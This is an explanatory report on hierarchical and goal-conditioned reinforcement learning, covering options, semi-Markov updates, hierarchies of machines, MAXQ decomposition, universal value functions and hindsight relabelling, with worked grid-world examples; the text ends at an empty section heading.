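# Hierarchical and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning: how abstract actions and self-chosen subgoals change agent behaviour

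## What are hierarchical and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and collecting a numerical reward. In its basic form, the agent makes one small choice at a time, such as a motor command, a move on a grid or a token of text. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds larger choices that take many small ones to carry out, such as "go to the east door". Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy, or rule of behaviour, that takes a goal as an input, so the same agent can head for the east door in one run and the far corner in the next. Either idea works without the other, but researchers often combine them, with one part of the agent setting goals and another part reaching them.

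### A robot in four rooms

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a small example that can also introduce the field's vocabulary. Walls divide a grid of cells into four rooms, with one-cell doorways between neighbouring rooms. Suppose a robot starts in a corner of one room and has to fetch an object from a distant doorway.

The *state* is the robot's situation, here the cell it stands in. An *action* is a choice the robot makes in a state, here to move up, down, left or right. These are primitive actions, the smallest choices the environment accepts. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and it involves chance. In Sutton and colleagues' grid, a move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. A robot that runs into a wall stays where it is. The *reward* is 0 for every move and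 1 for picking up the object, which ends the run. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much, so the robot does better to reach the object quickly. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

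A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *state value* V(s) of a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts in state s and follows that policy:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. An agent that has the action values of the best policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the largest Q in each state.

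Some numbers help here. The object's own cell has a value of 1. If the robot never slipped, a cell ten moves away would have a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and a cell twenty moves away about 0.12. With slips the values are lower, and the agent has to work them out from one another, since the best value of a cell depends on the values of the cells it leads to:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

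The sum runs over the possible next states s′. One way to solve such equations is to set every value except the object's to 0 and then recompute all cells in repeated sweeps. In the first sweep, a cell next to the object gets 0.9 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.6, and every cell further out stays at 0. In the second sweep, the cells two moves away get 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.36. Values spread one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps Sutton and colleagues still found zeros in most of the grid.

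This calculation is *planning*, and it presupposes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. A learning agent usually does not, and has to estimate values from experience. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent corrects its estimate after each step from s to s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

In *online* learning, the agent acts in the environment and learns from what happens. In *offline* learning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings, perhaps of another robot or of a person steering one, and cannot try an action to see where it leads. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), sorts methods for finding useful abstract actions into three groups: online methods, offline methods, and methods that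 draw on large pre-trained models such as language models.

### Why long tasks are hard

The *horizon* is the number of decisions between an action and the outcome that matters. Two difficulties grow with it.

*Exploration* is the problem of deciding what data to collect, even when collecting it brings no immediate reward. Until the robot first finds the object by chance, every reward it has seen is 0 and all four moves look equally good. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with a chain of states. In each state, one action leads a step further and the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that picks at random gets through ten such choices about once in 1,000 attempts and through twenty about once in a million. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar chain, where reaching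 the end at random also takes on the order of 2ᴺ attempts for length N. In its experiments, a common strategy that mixes random moves with the ones that currently look best did worse than purely random moves before the first reward, because the agent had no evidence yet about which moves were best.

The 2017 paper treats the chain as very representative of tasks with rare rewards. That seems right for tasks where a mistake can't be undone. The four rooms are easier because a wrong move only delays the robot, which can step back. The robot eventually finds the object by wandering randomly, though this takes longer as the rooms grow.

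If the robot reaches the object after 300 moves and receives a reward, it must work out which moves mattered. This problem is called *credit assignment*. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and define it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is hard because a reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it, and because a good result may be due to luck. The survey gives the example of a tiny MDP in which only the first action affects the outcome. Similarly, leaving the first room by the right door can matter more to the robot's success than dozens of small corrections afterwards.

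Q-learning is slow to learn long tasks because of how its update rule passes credit back. The first success raises only the value of the final action above zero, whether that is the move into the object's cell or the pick-up itself. Each later attempt passes the credit back by roughly one cell, so the value of a choice made twenty moves earlier doesn't change until the agent has succeeded many times. Methods that pass credit back over several steps at once need fewer successes, but they also credit moves that did nothing useful.

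An agent that learns offline still faces the credit problem, but it can no longer explore. If nobody in the recordings ever went through the north door, the agent has no way to find out what lies behind it.

### The same task with abstract actions

According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), researchers first introduced hierarchies to make long-term credit assignment easier. An *abstract action* is a single choice that the agent carries out through many primitive actions. In the robot's task, Sutton and colleagues gave the agent eight abstract actions, two for each room, each leading from any cell in the room to one of its two doorways. They defined these as *options*, which are abstract actions that specify where they may start, what policy they follow and when they stop. The *high-level policy* is the part of the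 agent that chooses among abstract actions. A *flat agent* has no such layer and chooses only among primitive actions.

When "go to the east door" is a single choice, every cell in the grid is at most two decisions away from the object in its doorway. Values therefore spread room by room. After the first sweep, all cells in the two rooms next to the object had accurate values, and after the second, all cells in the grid did. The doorway options also sped up exploration. In separate learning runs, agents with these options reached the goal much sooner even on their first attempt, when they had no values to go by.

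Sutton and colleagues point out that a goal in a doorway is a favourable case, because the options lead exactly there. They also put the goal in the middle of a room. An agent with only the doorway options could not plan a complete solution, and in the learning runs it ended up worse than the others because it could reach the goal only by accident while moving between doorways. An agent with both doorway options and primitive actions planned cell by cell until its values reached a doorway, then room by room. By the fourth sweep its values were nearly correct everywhere, whereas primitive actions alone would have covered only the cells within three moves of the goal.

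The designers built these options by hand and supplied accurate predictions of where each would end, so the experiment measures how much good abstract actions help an agent that does not have to find them. Klissarov and colleagues warn that an agent that has to discover them itself can use more data and computation on the search than a flat agent needs for the whole task. They also note that primitive actions are always enough to express the best policy. Abstract actions therefore never raise the best result possible in principle, but they do change which behaviour an agent finds first and how soon it finds it.

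### The same task with a goal as input

If the object is in a different cell each day, an agent with an ordinary policy has to relearn many of its values, because they depend on the old location. A *goal-conditioned policy*, written π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as a second input alongside the state s and gives the probability of each action a. The goal is now "reach cell x", so a new location only changes x. Much of what the agent learns about moving through a room to reach one cell also helps it reach nearby cells.

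Learning is difficult because each goal has its own rare reward. Blier and Ollivier (2021) observe in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that an agent in a large space has almost no chance of reaching any given goal, so it has little to learn from. A common remedy is relabelling, which reuses a recorded trajectory as if an outcome the agent did reach had been its goal.

A goal-conditioned policy does not shorten the horizon by itself. The robot still chooses an action at every cell, and reaching a cell at the far end of the grid still takes twenty or more decisions.

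### A high-level policy that supplies the goals

The two ideas complement each other. The high-level policy observes the state and chooses a *subgoal*, an intermediate outcome that should help with the task, such as reaching the cell in the east doorway. A goal-conditioned policy, acting as the *low-level policy*, takes that cell as input and chooses primitive actions until it reaches the cell or runs out of time. The high-level policy then chooses the next cell. The low-level policy learns from a *subgoal reward* for reaching the chosen cell, while the high-level policy learns from the task reward for fetching the object. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this arrangement as a manager that gives goals to a worker, and stresses that it is flexible because the manager can choose from a whole space of goals rather than a limited list of options.

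Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, tried an early form of this on a small grid with unreliable moves, where some cells were marked as landmarks. To reach a distant goal, the agent aimed at the next landmark on the shortest chain towards it. It switched to the following landmark as soon as it entered a new region, usually without reaching the one it had been aiming at. Over ten runs of 20,000 steps, with a new random goal after every success, this agent did better early on than one that aimed straight for the goal. It did slightly worse once both had learned the grid, partly because following landmarks took it on some detours.

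### Origins

Planning programs used larger units of action from the early 1970s, before reinforcement learning took its present form. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton repeatedly divided a maze into quarters and put a manager in charge of each. Each manager set tasks for the managers below it and rewarded them for obeying. On a maze of 32 by 32 cells, the system learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first and much faster later, though Dayan and Hinton had barely tuned the settings and advised caution in interpreting the result. In the same year, Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* presented a method for learning to reach changing goals that carries knowledge over from one goal to the next. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues introduced options, which gave the field a common definition of an abstract action. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement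 Learning* (2017) rebuilt the managers with neural networks and relaxed one of the original rules by letting the lower level receive the task reward in addition to its subgoal reward.

### Three things that are easily confused

A hierarchical agent may act over longer timescales, act in a more meaningful space, or choose its own subgoals. Agents often do all three, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of another.

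A robot that has to repeat each move five times acts over longer periods, but "left, five times" has no more to do with rooms and doors than "left" has. It may still explore better than a robot that keeps moving back and forth in one place, and Klissarov and colleagues list commitment to a course of action as a benefit separate from searching at a higher level of abstraction. Actions can also be made more meaningful without lasting longer. A robot arm whose controller accepts hand positions instead of joint forces may still decide at every instant, but its choices now relate more directly to the task.

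Agents vary in how freely they can choose subgoals. The agent in the four rooms chose the order in which it visited doorways that its designers had picked. Dayan and Hinton's managers had at most five commands, one for each compass direction and one to search the current area. A high-level policy that can choose any cell as a subgoal has more freedom, because it can choose cells that no designer had in mind. An agent that invents its own abstract actions has even more freedom.

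Under a principle that Dayan and Hinton called reward hiding, the upper level, or manager, rewards the lower level for carrying out an order even when the order does nothing for the task. The lower level can therefore become competent long before the upper level learns which subgoals to set. But a competent lower level will carry out a bad subgoal as efficiently as a good one, so the quality of the final behaviour depends heavily on who or what sets the subgoals. A subgoal such as "reach the stairs" is far easier for a person to read and correct than a stream of joint forces, and Klissarov and colleagues think this could help keep agents in line with human intentions.

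This report covers how abstract actions change the way an agent learns, explores and ultimately behaves, and what follows for safety when the agent, rather than its designer, picks the subgoals.

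## How does an agent learn with actions that last many steps?

The Q-learning update for primitive actions assumes that every choice takes one step. An action such as "go to the east door" might take three steps or thirteen, depending on where the robot starts and how often it slips. To learn with such actions, an agent needs an exact description of each one and an update that accounts for how long it lasted.

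### The three parts of an option

Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The *policy* π gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- The *termination function* β(s) gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state s.

For the option "go to the east door" in the four rooms, the initiation set I contains the cells of the room and the other doorway that leads into it. The policy follows a shortest path to the east doorway while keeping the risk of accidentally entering the other doorway low. The termination probability β is 0 in every cell of the room and 1 everywhere outside it, including the doorways. If the robot slips into the wrong doorway, the option ends and the robot chooses again.

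The initiation set I and termination condition β also reduce the designer's work, because the policy only has to cover states in which the option can run. For example, a routine for docking with a battery charger only needs to work where the charger is in sight.

A primitive action is also an option. It can start wherever the action is available, it always picks that action, and it stops after one step. A high-level policy can therefore choose from a single list that includes both one-cell moves and trips across a room.

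In a *Markov option*, the policy and the stopping rule depend only on the current state. Such an option cannot be set to stop after twenty steps, because the state does not include how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow *semi-Markov options*, whose policy and stopping rule may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

### An update for choices of any length

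The number of steps k between one choice of option and the next varies. If we consider only the moments when the agent chooses, its problem is a *semi-Markov decision process*, or SMDP, in which an action can take a variable amount of time. An SMDP consists of states, actions, the expected discounted reward of each action in each state, and the joint probabilities of where the action ends and how long it takes.

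Sutton and colleagues show that any MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP. Once an option begins in a given state, its own rules and the environment's transition probabilities determine its expected reward and the probabilities of each end state and duration. Learning methods and convergence proofs already developed for SMDPs therefore apply to options.

The learning rule comes from splitting the discounted reward in two. Say that option o starts in state s, runs for k steps with rewards r₁ to rₖ, and ends in state s′. The discounted reward from s onwards is

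r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ(rₖ₊₁ + γrₖ₊₂ + …)

Call the first k terms R. The bracket is the discounted reward from s′ onwards, and the agent already has an estimate of the best it can do from there, namely the largest Q(s′, o′) over the options available in s′. With that estimate in place of the bracket, the update becomes

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[R + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

When k = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. The factor γᵏ discounts the rewards that follow an option more heavily when the option takes longer. With a plain γ, the agent would treat a fifty-step detour as if it took one step, and would have too little reason to prefer a quicker option. Under conditions similar to those for Q-learning, the estimates converge to the best values the agent can obtain using only its set of options.

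### A corridor of twenty steps

A corridor has cells numbered from 0 to 20. In each episode the agent walks once from cell 0 to cell 20. It receives a reward of 1 on the last step and 0 on every other step. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the learning rate α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate completely.

A flat agent updates after every step, so the reward moves back one cell per episode, as in the four rooms. The step from cell 19 gets a value of 1 in the first episode, the step from cell 18 gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the second, and the reward reaches cell 0 in the twentieth.

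A second agent has four options of five steps each, which start in cells 0, 5, 10 and 15. The last option collects the reward on its fifth step, so R = 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and the agent stores this value for cell 15 after one episode. In the second episode, it stores 0.9⁵ × 0.656, or about 0.387, for cell 10. By the end of the fourth episode, the value of cell 0 also reflects the reward.

| Episode | Newest value, one-step updates | Newest value, five-step options |
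|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 19: 1 | cell 15: 0.656 |
| 2 | cell 18: 0.9 | cell 10: 0.387 |
| 3 | cell 17: 0.81 | cell 5: 0.229 |
| 4 | cell 16: 0.729 | cell 0: 0.135 |
| 20 | cell 0: 0.135 | no change |

Both agents give the start a value of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, because the walk takes twenty steps either way. If the second agent discounted only once per option, it would overvalue the start at 0.9³ × 0.656, or about 0.478.

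The fivefold saving depends on the order of the updates. If a flat agent stored the whole episode and then updated from the last step back to the first, the reward would reach cell 0's value in a single episode, without options. The second agent also has values for only four cells, so it would have no estimate if it started in cell 7.

### Predicting where an option leads

An agent that plans, instead of learning by trial, needs to predict the outcome of each option. The *model* of an option has two parts for every state s in which it can start. One is the expected value of R, written r(s, o). The other covers the end states and combines how likely each one is with how long it takes to get there:

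p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ P(s′, k) γᵏ

Here P(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in s′ after exactly k steps. In the corridor, the first option always ends in cell 5 after five steps, so its entry for cell 5 is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the option took five steps half the time and seven steps the other half, the entry would fall to about 0.53. The entries shrink with delay and add up to less than 1, so they are not true probabilities.

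As the model already contains the discount, the planning equation has the same form as the one for primitive actions:

V(s) = maxₒ [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)]

The sweeps that filled in the four rooms' values room by room used this equation. Each sweep also took little computation, because the agent compared two doorway options in each cell instead of four moves, and an option could end in only two places, whereas a slippery move had four possible results. Klissarov and colleagues add that a learned model is never quite right and that its errors build up each time the agent applies it. A model of a long action covers the same stretch of time in fewer applications, so fewer errors build up.

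If the option models are correct, an agent that follows its plan will, on average, obtain exactly the value it calculated. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning methods that group states, which generally lack this guarantee even when their models are correct.

### Learning about several options from one step

With the SMDP update, the agent learns only when an option ends, and only about the option it ran. But one step can be evidence about many options. If the robot moves right in a cell where the routes to both doorways begin with that move, the agent can update its estimates for both doorway options and for the primitive action "right".

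Sutton and colleagues call this *intra-option learning*. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent applies the following update to every option o that would have chosen the same action:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o)]

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′)

U is the value of arriving in s′ while option o is running. The option continues with probability 1 − β(s′), in which case U uses the value of o in s′. Otherwise the option stops, and U uses the value of the best next option. The update has no γᵏ because it spans a single step.

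For Markov options with deterministic policies, Sutton and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct option values whichever options the agent runs, as long as it keeps trying every primitive action in every state. In one experiment in the four rooms, the agent chose its moves at random and never ran a doorway option, yet it learned the values of those options. In another, the agent learned models of the eight doorway options, and over 30 runs, intra-option updates reduced the errors considerably faster than updates made only when an option ended.

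One-step updates apply to more options, but in the corridor they would again carry credit back only one cell per episode. An agent can get both benefits by using another observation from Sutton and colleagues. When a Markov option runs from cell 15 to cell 20, it has in effect also started in cells 16, 17, 18 and 19, so the agent can also learn from the jump from each of those cells to the end. With these extra updates, the second agent would have correct values for all twenty cells after four episodes.

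Agents can learn the policies inside options in a similar way. Sutton and colleagues rewarded each doorway option with 1 for ending in its target doorway and 0 for leaving the room anywhere else. The robot moved at random while Q-learning ran separately for each option, and the learned values reliably approached the ideal ones. The designers chose the doorways as subgoals, whereas later methods such as option-critic learn each option's policy and stopping rule from the task reward.

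### Programs that leave some choices open

A designer may know the outline of a good plan without knowing every decision in it. Parr and Russell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, let the designer write the known part as a program and leave the rest to learning. They call such a program a hierarchical abstract machine. It can be in four kinds of state:

- An action state carries out a primitive action.
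- A call state starts another machine as a subroutine.
- A choice state lists several ways to continue, and the agent learns which one to take.
- A stop state returns control to the machine that made the call.

Even a one-line machine such as "repeatedly choose right or down" removes every policy that ever goes up or left.

Parr and Russell tested the idea on a maze with about 3,600 states, in which obstacles block the hallways. The top machine chooses a direction at each intersection. One of four hallway machines then takes over, and at every obstacle it chooses among four strategies, two that back away and two that follow the wall. A third level turns the strategy into moves. The designers left the choice of strategy open because concave obstacles can trap a robot that follows walls, while backing away gets round any obstacle in this maze but can waste time.

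To learn, the agent tracks both the state of the maze and its place in the program. The agent has decisions to make only at the program's choice points, so these again form an SMDP. From one choice point to the next, the agent adds up the discounted reward and multiplies the discounts together. It then applies the same kind of update as for options.

With this method the agent needed 270,000 iterations to reach the performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. Even after 20,000,000 iterations, Q-learning did not do as well as this method. Planning with a known model took 185 seconds instead of 4,544, plus 866 seconds to combine the program with the maze. Parr and Russell attribute the speed-up to the knowledge in the program. They also note that better versions of Q-learning exist, though these would help both agents. The 33-fold reduction in iterations was measured with a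 well-written program in one maze, against a simple form of Q-learning.

### A tree of subtasks

In the third approach, the designer does not describe behaviour at all, but breaks the task into subtasks and specifies when each one is finished. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates this with a taxi on a grid of five by five cells. A passenger waits at one of four marked locations and wants to go to one of the four. Every action costs 1, a successful delivery earns 20, and an attempt to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place costs 10. The tree of subtasks looks like this:

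```
Root (the whole task)
├── Get the passenger
│   ├── Navigate to the passenger ── north, south, east, west
│   └── Pick up
└── Put the passenger at the destination
    ├── Navigate to the destination ── north, south, east, west
    └── Put down
```

The two Navigate entries are the same subtask with different targets, so what the taxi learns on the way to passengers also helps it deliver them. Each subtask has a condition for when it ends, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a subgoal reward for the states in which it can end. The subgoal reward affects only the policy of that subtask. The agent keeps a separate set of values without this reward for use higher up in the tree, because invented rewards would distort the choices there.

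Dietterich's main idea is to split the value of a choice into two parts. For an agent that is working on subtask i and chooses action or subtask a in state s,

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while action a runs from state s. The *completion function* C(i, s, a) is the expected reward for finishing subtask i after a ends. The value of choosing a within subtask i is the sum of the two. If a is itself a subtask, V(a, s) splits into the same two parts, and so on down to the primitive actions.

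Suppose the taxi is one cell south of the passenger, and the trip to the destination takes seven moves. The taxi needs ten actions: one move north, the pick-up, seven moves to the destination and the put-down. Each action earns −1 and the delivery earns 20, so the value is 10. The tree gives the same value as a sum of four terms. The move north contributes −1. That move finishes Navigate, so completing Navigate adds 0. Completing Get requires only the pick-up, which adds −1. Completing Root requires the last eight actions and earns the 20, which adds 12. The sum is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

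This split lets each subtask ignore whatever does not affect it. The best route to a location is the same whether or not the taxi carries a passenger, so Navigate needs no information about passengers. Leaving out such information is called *state abstraction*, and it is essential. The taxi task has 500 states, so a flat agent with six actions stores 3,000 values. The tree requires 14,000 values if every subtask considers the full state, but only 632 if each considers just what it needs. On a harder version of the task, the agent with state abstraction learned much faster than flat Q-learning, but an agent with the same tree and no state abstraction took longer to converge than flat Q-learning.

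Some details that look irrelevant to a subtask are not safe to leave out. Dietterich imagines a taxi that receives a penalty of 20 if it runs out of fuel. The fuel level should not influence the route to a given location, but if the Navigate subtask's state omits it, the penalty can arrive mid-drive and cannot be predicted from that state. The designer then has to assign the penalty by hand to the top of the task tree, where the choice to refuel belongs.

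### Three meanings of "best"

A hierarchy rules out some policies, so "the best policy" can mean three things. The *flat optimum* is the best policy when any primitive action is allowed in any state. A *hierarchically optimal* policy is the best among those the hierarchy permits. In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of its smaller subtasks, without regard to what happens after the subtask ends.

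Dietterich shows the difference with two rooms that share a wall with an upper and a lower door. The robot starts in the left room, the goal is in the right room, and every move gives a reward of −1. One subtask is to leave the left room and the other is to reach the goal. After going through a door, the robot needs 2 more moves if it used the upper door and 6 if it used the lower one. If the robot starts in a cell where it needs 3 moves to get through the lower door and 5 to get through the upper one, the best policy for the first subtask is to take the lower door, because both doors give the same subgoal reward and the lower one is nearer. The whole trip then takes 3 + 6 = 9 moves. The hierarchy also permits going through the upper door, which would take 5 + 2 = 7 moves.

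In Dietterich's maze, the better of these two routes is also the flat optimum. Suppose we add a hatch to the left room that leads to the goal in 4 moves. The robot has to pull a lever to open it, but the designer left "pull" out of the actions for leaving the room. The flat optimum then takes 4 moves, the hierarchically optimal policy takes 7 and the recursively optimal policy takes 9.

Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because, if a subtask's policy does not depend on what comes next, the agent can learn it once, use it anywhere in the tree and ignore much of the state. The designer can close the gap between 9 and 7 moves by setting the subgoal rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, which are the true values of standing at each door. But this requires knowing much of the solution in advance. Methods that start with guesses and correct them have to solve the problem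 repeatedly, which can take as long as solving it without a hierarchy.

A badly defined subtask can cause worse problems than a detour. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer, by analogy with the left room, treats the right room's subtask as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room. It then leaves again to complete the subtask there, and repeats this loop forever.

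The three approaches differ in what the designer supplies and in which standard the learning methods reach:

| Approach | The designer supplies | The agent learns | Learning converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of options | complete options | which option to choose | a hierarchically optimal policy |
| Abstract machines | a program with open choices | what to do at each choice state | a hierarchically optimal policy |
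| MAXQ | subtasks, ending conditions and subgoal rewards | a policy for every subtask | a recursively optimal policy |

If the set of options includes all primitive actions, learning converges to the same optimum as it would with primitive actions alone. Dietterich points out that it is then hard to prove whether the longer options speed up learning, and that they may slow it down.

The harder taxi task shows that the restriction can keep an agent from finding the optimal policy. The taxi sometimes slips sideways, and shortly after the pick-up the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. The tree commits the taxi to driving to the old destination before it can choose again, while a flat agent can turn round at once. Over 100 runs, Dietterich's MAXQ agent with state abstraction reached the best policy possible within its tree after about 40,000 steps. Flat Q-learning took roughly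 twice as long to reach that level but went on to learn the optimal policy. The MAXQ agent also reached the optimum once it could abandon a subtask midway.

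## How does one policy learn to reach many different goals?

In Dietterich's taxi task, a single Navigate subtask handled travel to four locations. A goal-conditioned policy extends this idea to any target the designer can describe, including targets not seen in training.

### Goals, tests and rewards

A goal-conditioned task adds a *goal space* to the MDP, which is the set of all goals the agent may receive. Each goal g comes with a test f_g(s) that equals 1 if state s satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. An episode begins with a starting state and a goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. The usual reward for a step into state s′ is

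r = 0 if f_g(s′) = 1, and r = −1 otherwise

The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step that doesn't reach the goal, so the best policy takes the quickest route. The designer only has to recognise success, without knowing how to achieve it.

A goal can describe the whole state or only part of it. For a robot on a flat floor, "reach x = 3" leaves the other coordinate free. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) gave a robot arm goals that specified where a box should end up, within a few centimetres, but not the angles of the arm's joints. They also assumed that, for any state, it is easy to find a goal that the state satisfies. In the box task, that goal is the box's current position.

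### One value function for all goals

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) trains a single value function, V(s, g), that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. This function can exploit similarities between neighbouring goals as well as between neighbouring states. If an agent learned separate values for each goal, practising one goal would teach it nothing about the others.

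One of their designs represents the value as a product of two parts:

V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

Here φ(s) is a short list of numbers describing the state, and ψ(g) is a list of the same length describing the goal. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To find the lists, Schaul and colleagues put the known values in a table with one row per state and one column per goal, and looked for short lists that reproduce it. They then trained one neural network to turn a state into its list and another to do the same for goals. On a small grid world, this two-step method took about a tenth of the training steps needed to train the whole function directly. In a maze with four rooms, lists of three numbers captured much of the table. One number seemed to separate the middle of a room from its corners, and the other two seemed to encode which room a cell was in.

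The function can generalise to goals that were not used in training. In a grid with deadly lava blocks, Schaul and colleagues trained it on a random half of all possible goals, and it gave useful values for the other half. In a harder test, they trained it only on goals in three of the four rooms, and the resulting policy could also reach goals in the fourth. This worked because the function represented states and goals in the same way, and its training had included the fourth room's cells as states, though never as goals.

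In these experiments, Schaul and colleagues supplied the correct values for the training pairs. They also describe ways to learn the function from rewards alone, including an update much like Q-learning with the goal as an extra input. But with that update, the agent still has few successes to learn from.

### Learning from a missed goal

Hindsight experience replay, the relabelling method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot starts in cell A and has to reach cell G. It moves right four times, through B, C and D to E, and runs out of time before reaching G. This trajectory has five states and four transitions.

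The agent first stores each transition with its original goal. It then stores a copy with E as the goal, since E is where the robot ended up, and recomputes the reward for that goal.

| Transition | Reward for goal G | Reward for goal E |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | −1 | −1 |
| B → C | −1 | −1 |
| C → D | −1 | −1 |
| D → E | −1 | 0 |

Unlike the original four transitions, which contain no success, the four copies make up a successful trip to E. The agent keeps both sets in a store called a *replay buffer* and updates its action values using random batches drawn from it. With γ = 0.9, and assuming no shorter route turns up, the values of moving right for goal E converge to 0 in D, −1 in C, −1.9 in B and −2.71 in A, so the agent has in effect learned how far each cell is from E.

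The copies are valid because the goal affects which action the robot picks but not what the action does. Moving right from D leads to E whatever the robot was trying to achieve. The agent does need an *off-policy* method such as Q-learning, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

The agent can also use other states of the episode as substitute goals. In the "future" strategy, it picks them at random from the states that came after the transition's start. A → B can then serve as practice for B, C, D or E, while D → E can only serve for E. The short trajectory offers ten different copies of this kind, of which four contain a success:

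- A → B, with goal B (reward 0), C, D or E (reward −1)
- B → C, with goal C (reward 0), D or E (reward −1)
- C → D, with goal D (reward 0) or E (reward −1)
- D → E, with goal E (reward 0)

### How much relabelling helps

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network trained with Q-learning, solved the puzzle only up to n = 13. With relabelling, it solved the puzzle easily up to n = 50. There are 8,192 possible rows of 13 bits and more than 10¹⁵ of 50 bits, so the agent trained with relabelling can have seen only a tiny fraction of the 50-bit targets. It must have learned a general rule, such as flipping the bits that differ from the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a bonus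 for visiting new states would not have helped the standard network, because there are too many states to search.

The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the agent solved none of them. Adding a bonus for reaching new states helped a little with sliding. With relabelling, the agent solved all three almost perfectly. When they transferred the lifting policy to a real arm, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had trained on exact box positions, while the real arm had to estimate them from camera images. After retraining with small random errors in the observations, it succeeded in all 5.

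The researchers also tried rewarding the arm for moving the box closer to the target. With these rewards the agent failed all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs, it learned not to touch the box at all. One likely reason is that pushing the box the wrong way was penalised more than leaving it alone. The distance reward also didn't match the researchers' goal, which was for the box to end up near the target.

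The amount of relabelling also affects performance. The "future" strategy with four or eight substitute goals per transition worked best on the arm. Beyond eight, performance fell because the buffer held too little experience with the original goals. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar trade-off when combining relabelling with AlphaZero, which learns by searching ahead through possible moves. On tasks including the 50-bit puzzle, the agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples and became unstable with too many.

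### Why relabelling can mislead when outcomes are random

Relabelling picks a goal after seeing what happened. In a world with chance events, this can make luck look like skill.

Suppose a robot wants to reach a hut across a river. Crossing by the bridge always takes three steps and, with γ = 0.9, has a value of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The robot can instead jump, which reaches the hut in one step with probability 0.1 and otherwise drops the robot into a pit, where it receives −1 at every step forever, for a value of −10. The true value of jumping is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the robot should take the bridge.

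Now suppose the robot has jumped 1,000 times, with the hut as its goal in only 10 of them. About 100 jumps landed at the hut, and relabelling turns each into a success for the goal "hut". The other 900 landed in the pit and become successes for the goal "pit". The agent also keeps the 10 original attempts at the hut, with about 1 success and 9 failures. Its data for jumping to the hut therefore contain 101 successes and 9 failures, so it estimates the value of jumping as 9/110 × (−10), or about −0.8, and chooses to jump rather than take the bridge.

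Blier and Ollivier prove that this bias disappears in deterministic environments, where an action that worked once will always work. They warn that in random environments the method can settle on poor policies because it overestimates risky actions. An agent could avoid the bias by choosing substitute goals regardless of the episode's outcome, but most of its copies would then contain no success. On the robot arm, substitute goals drawn from all of training did worse than those from the same episode.

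### Learning which states lead to the goal

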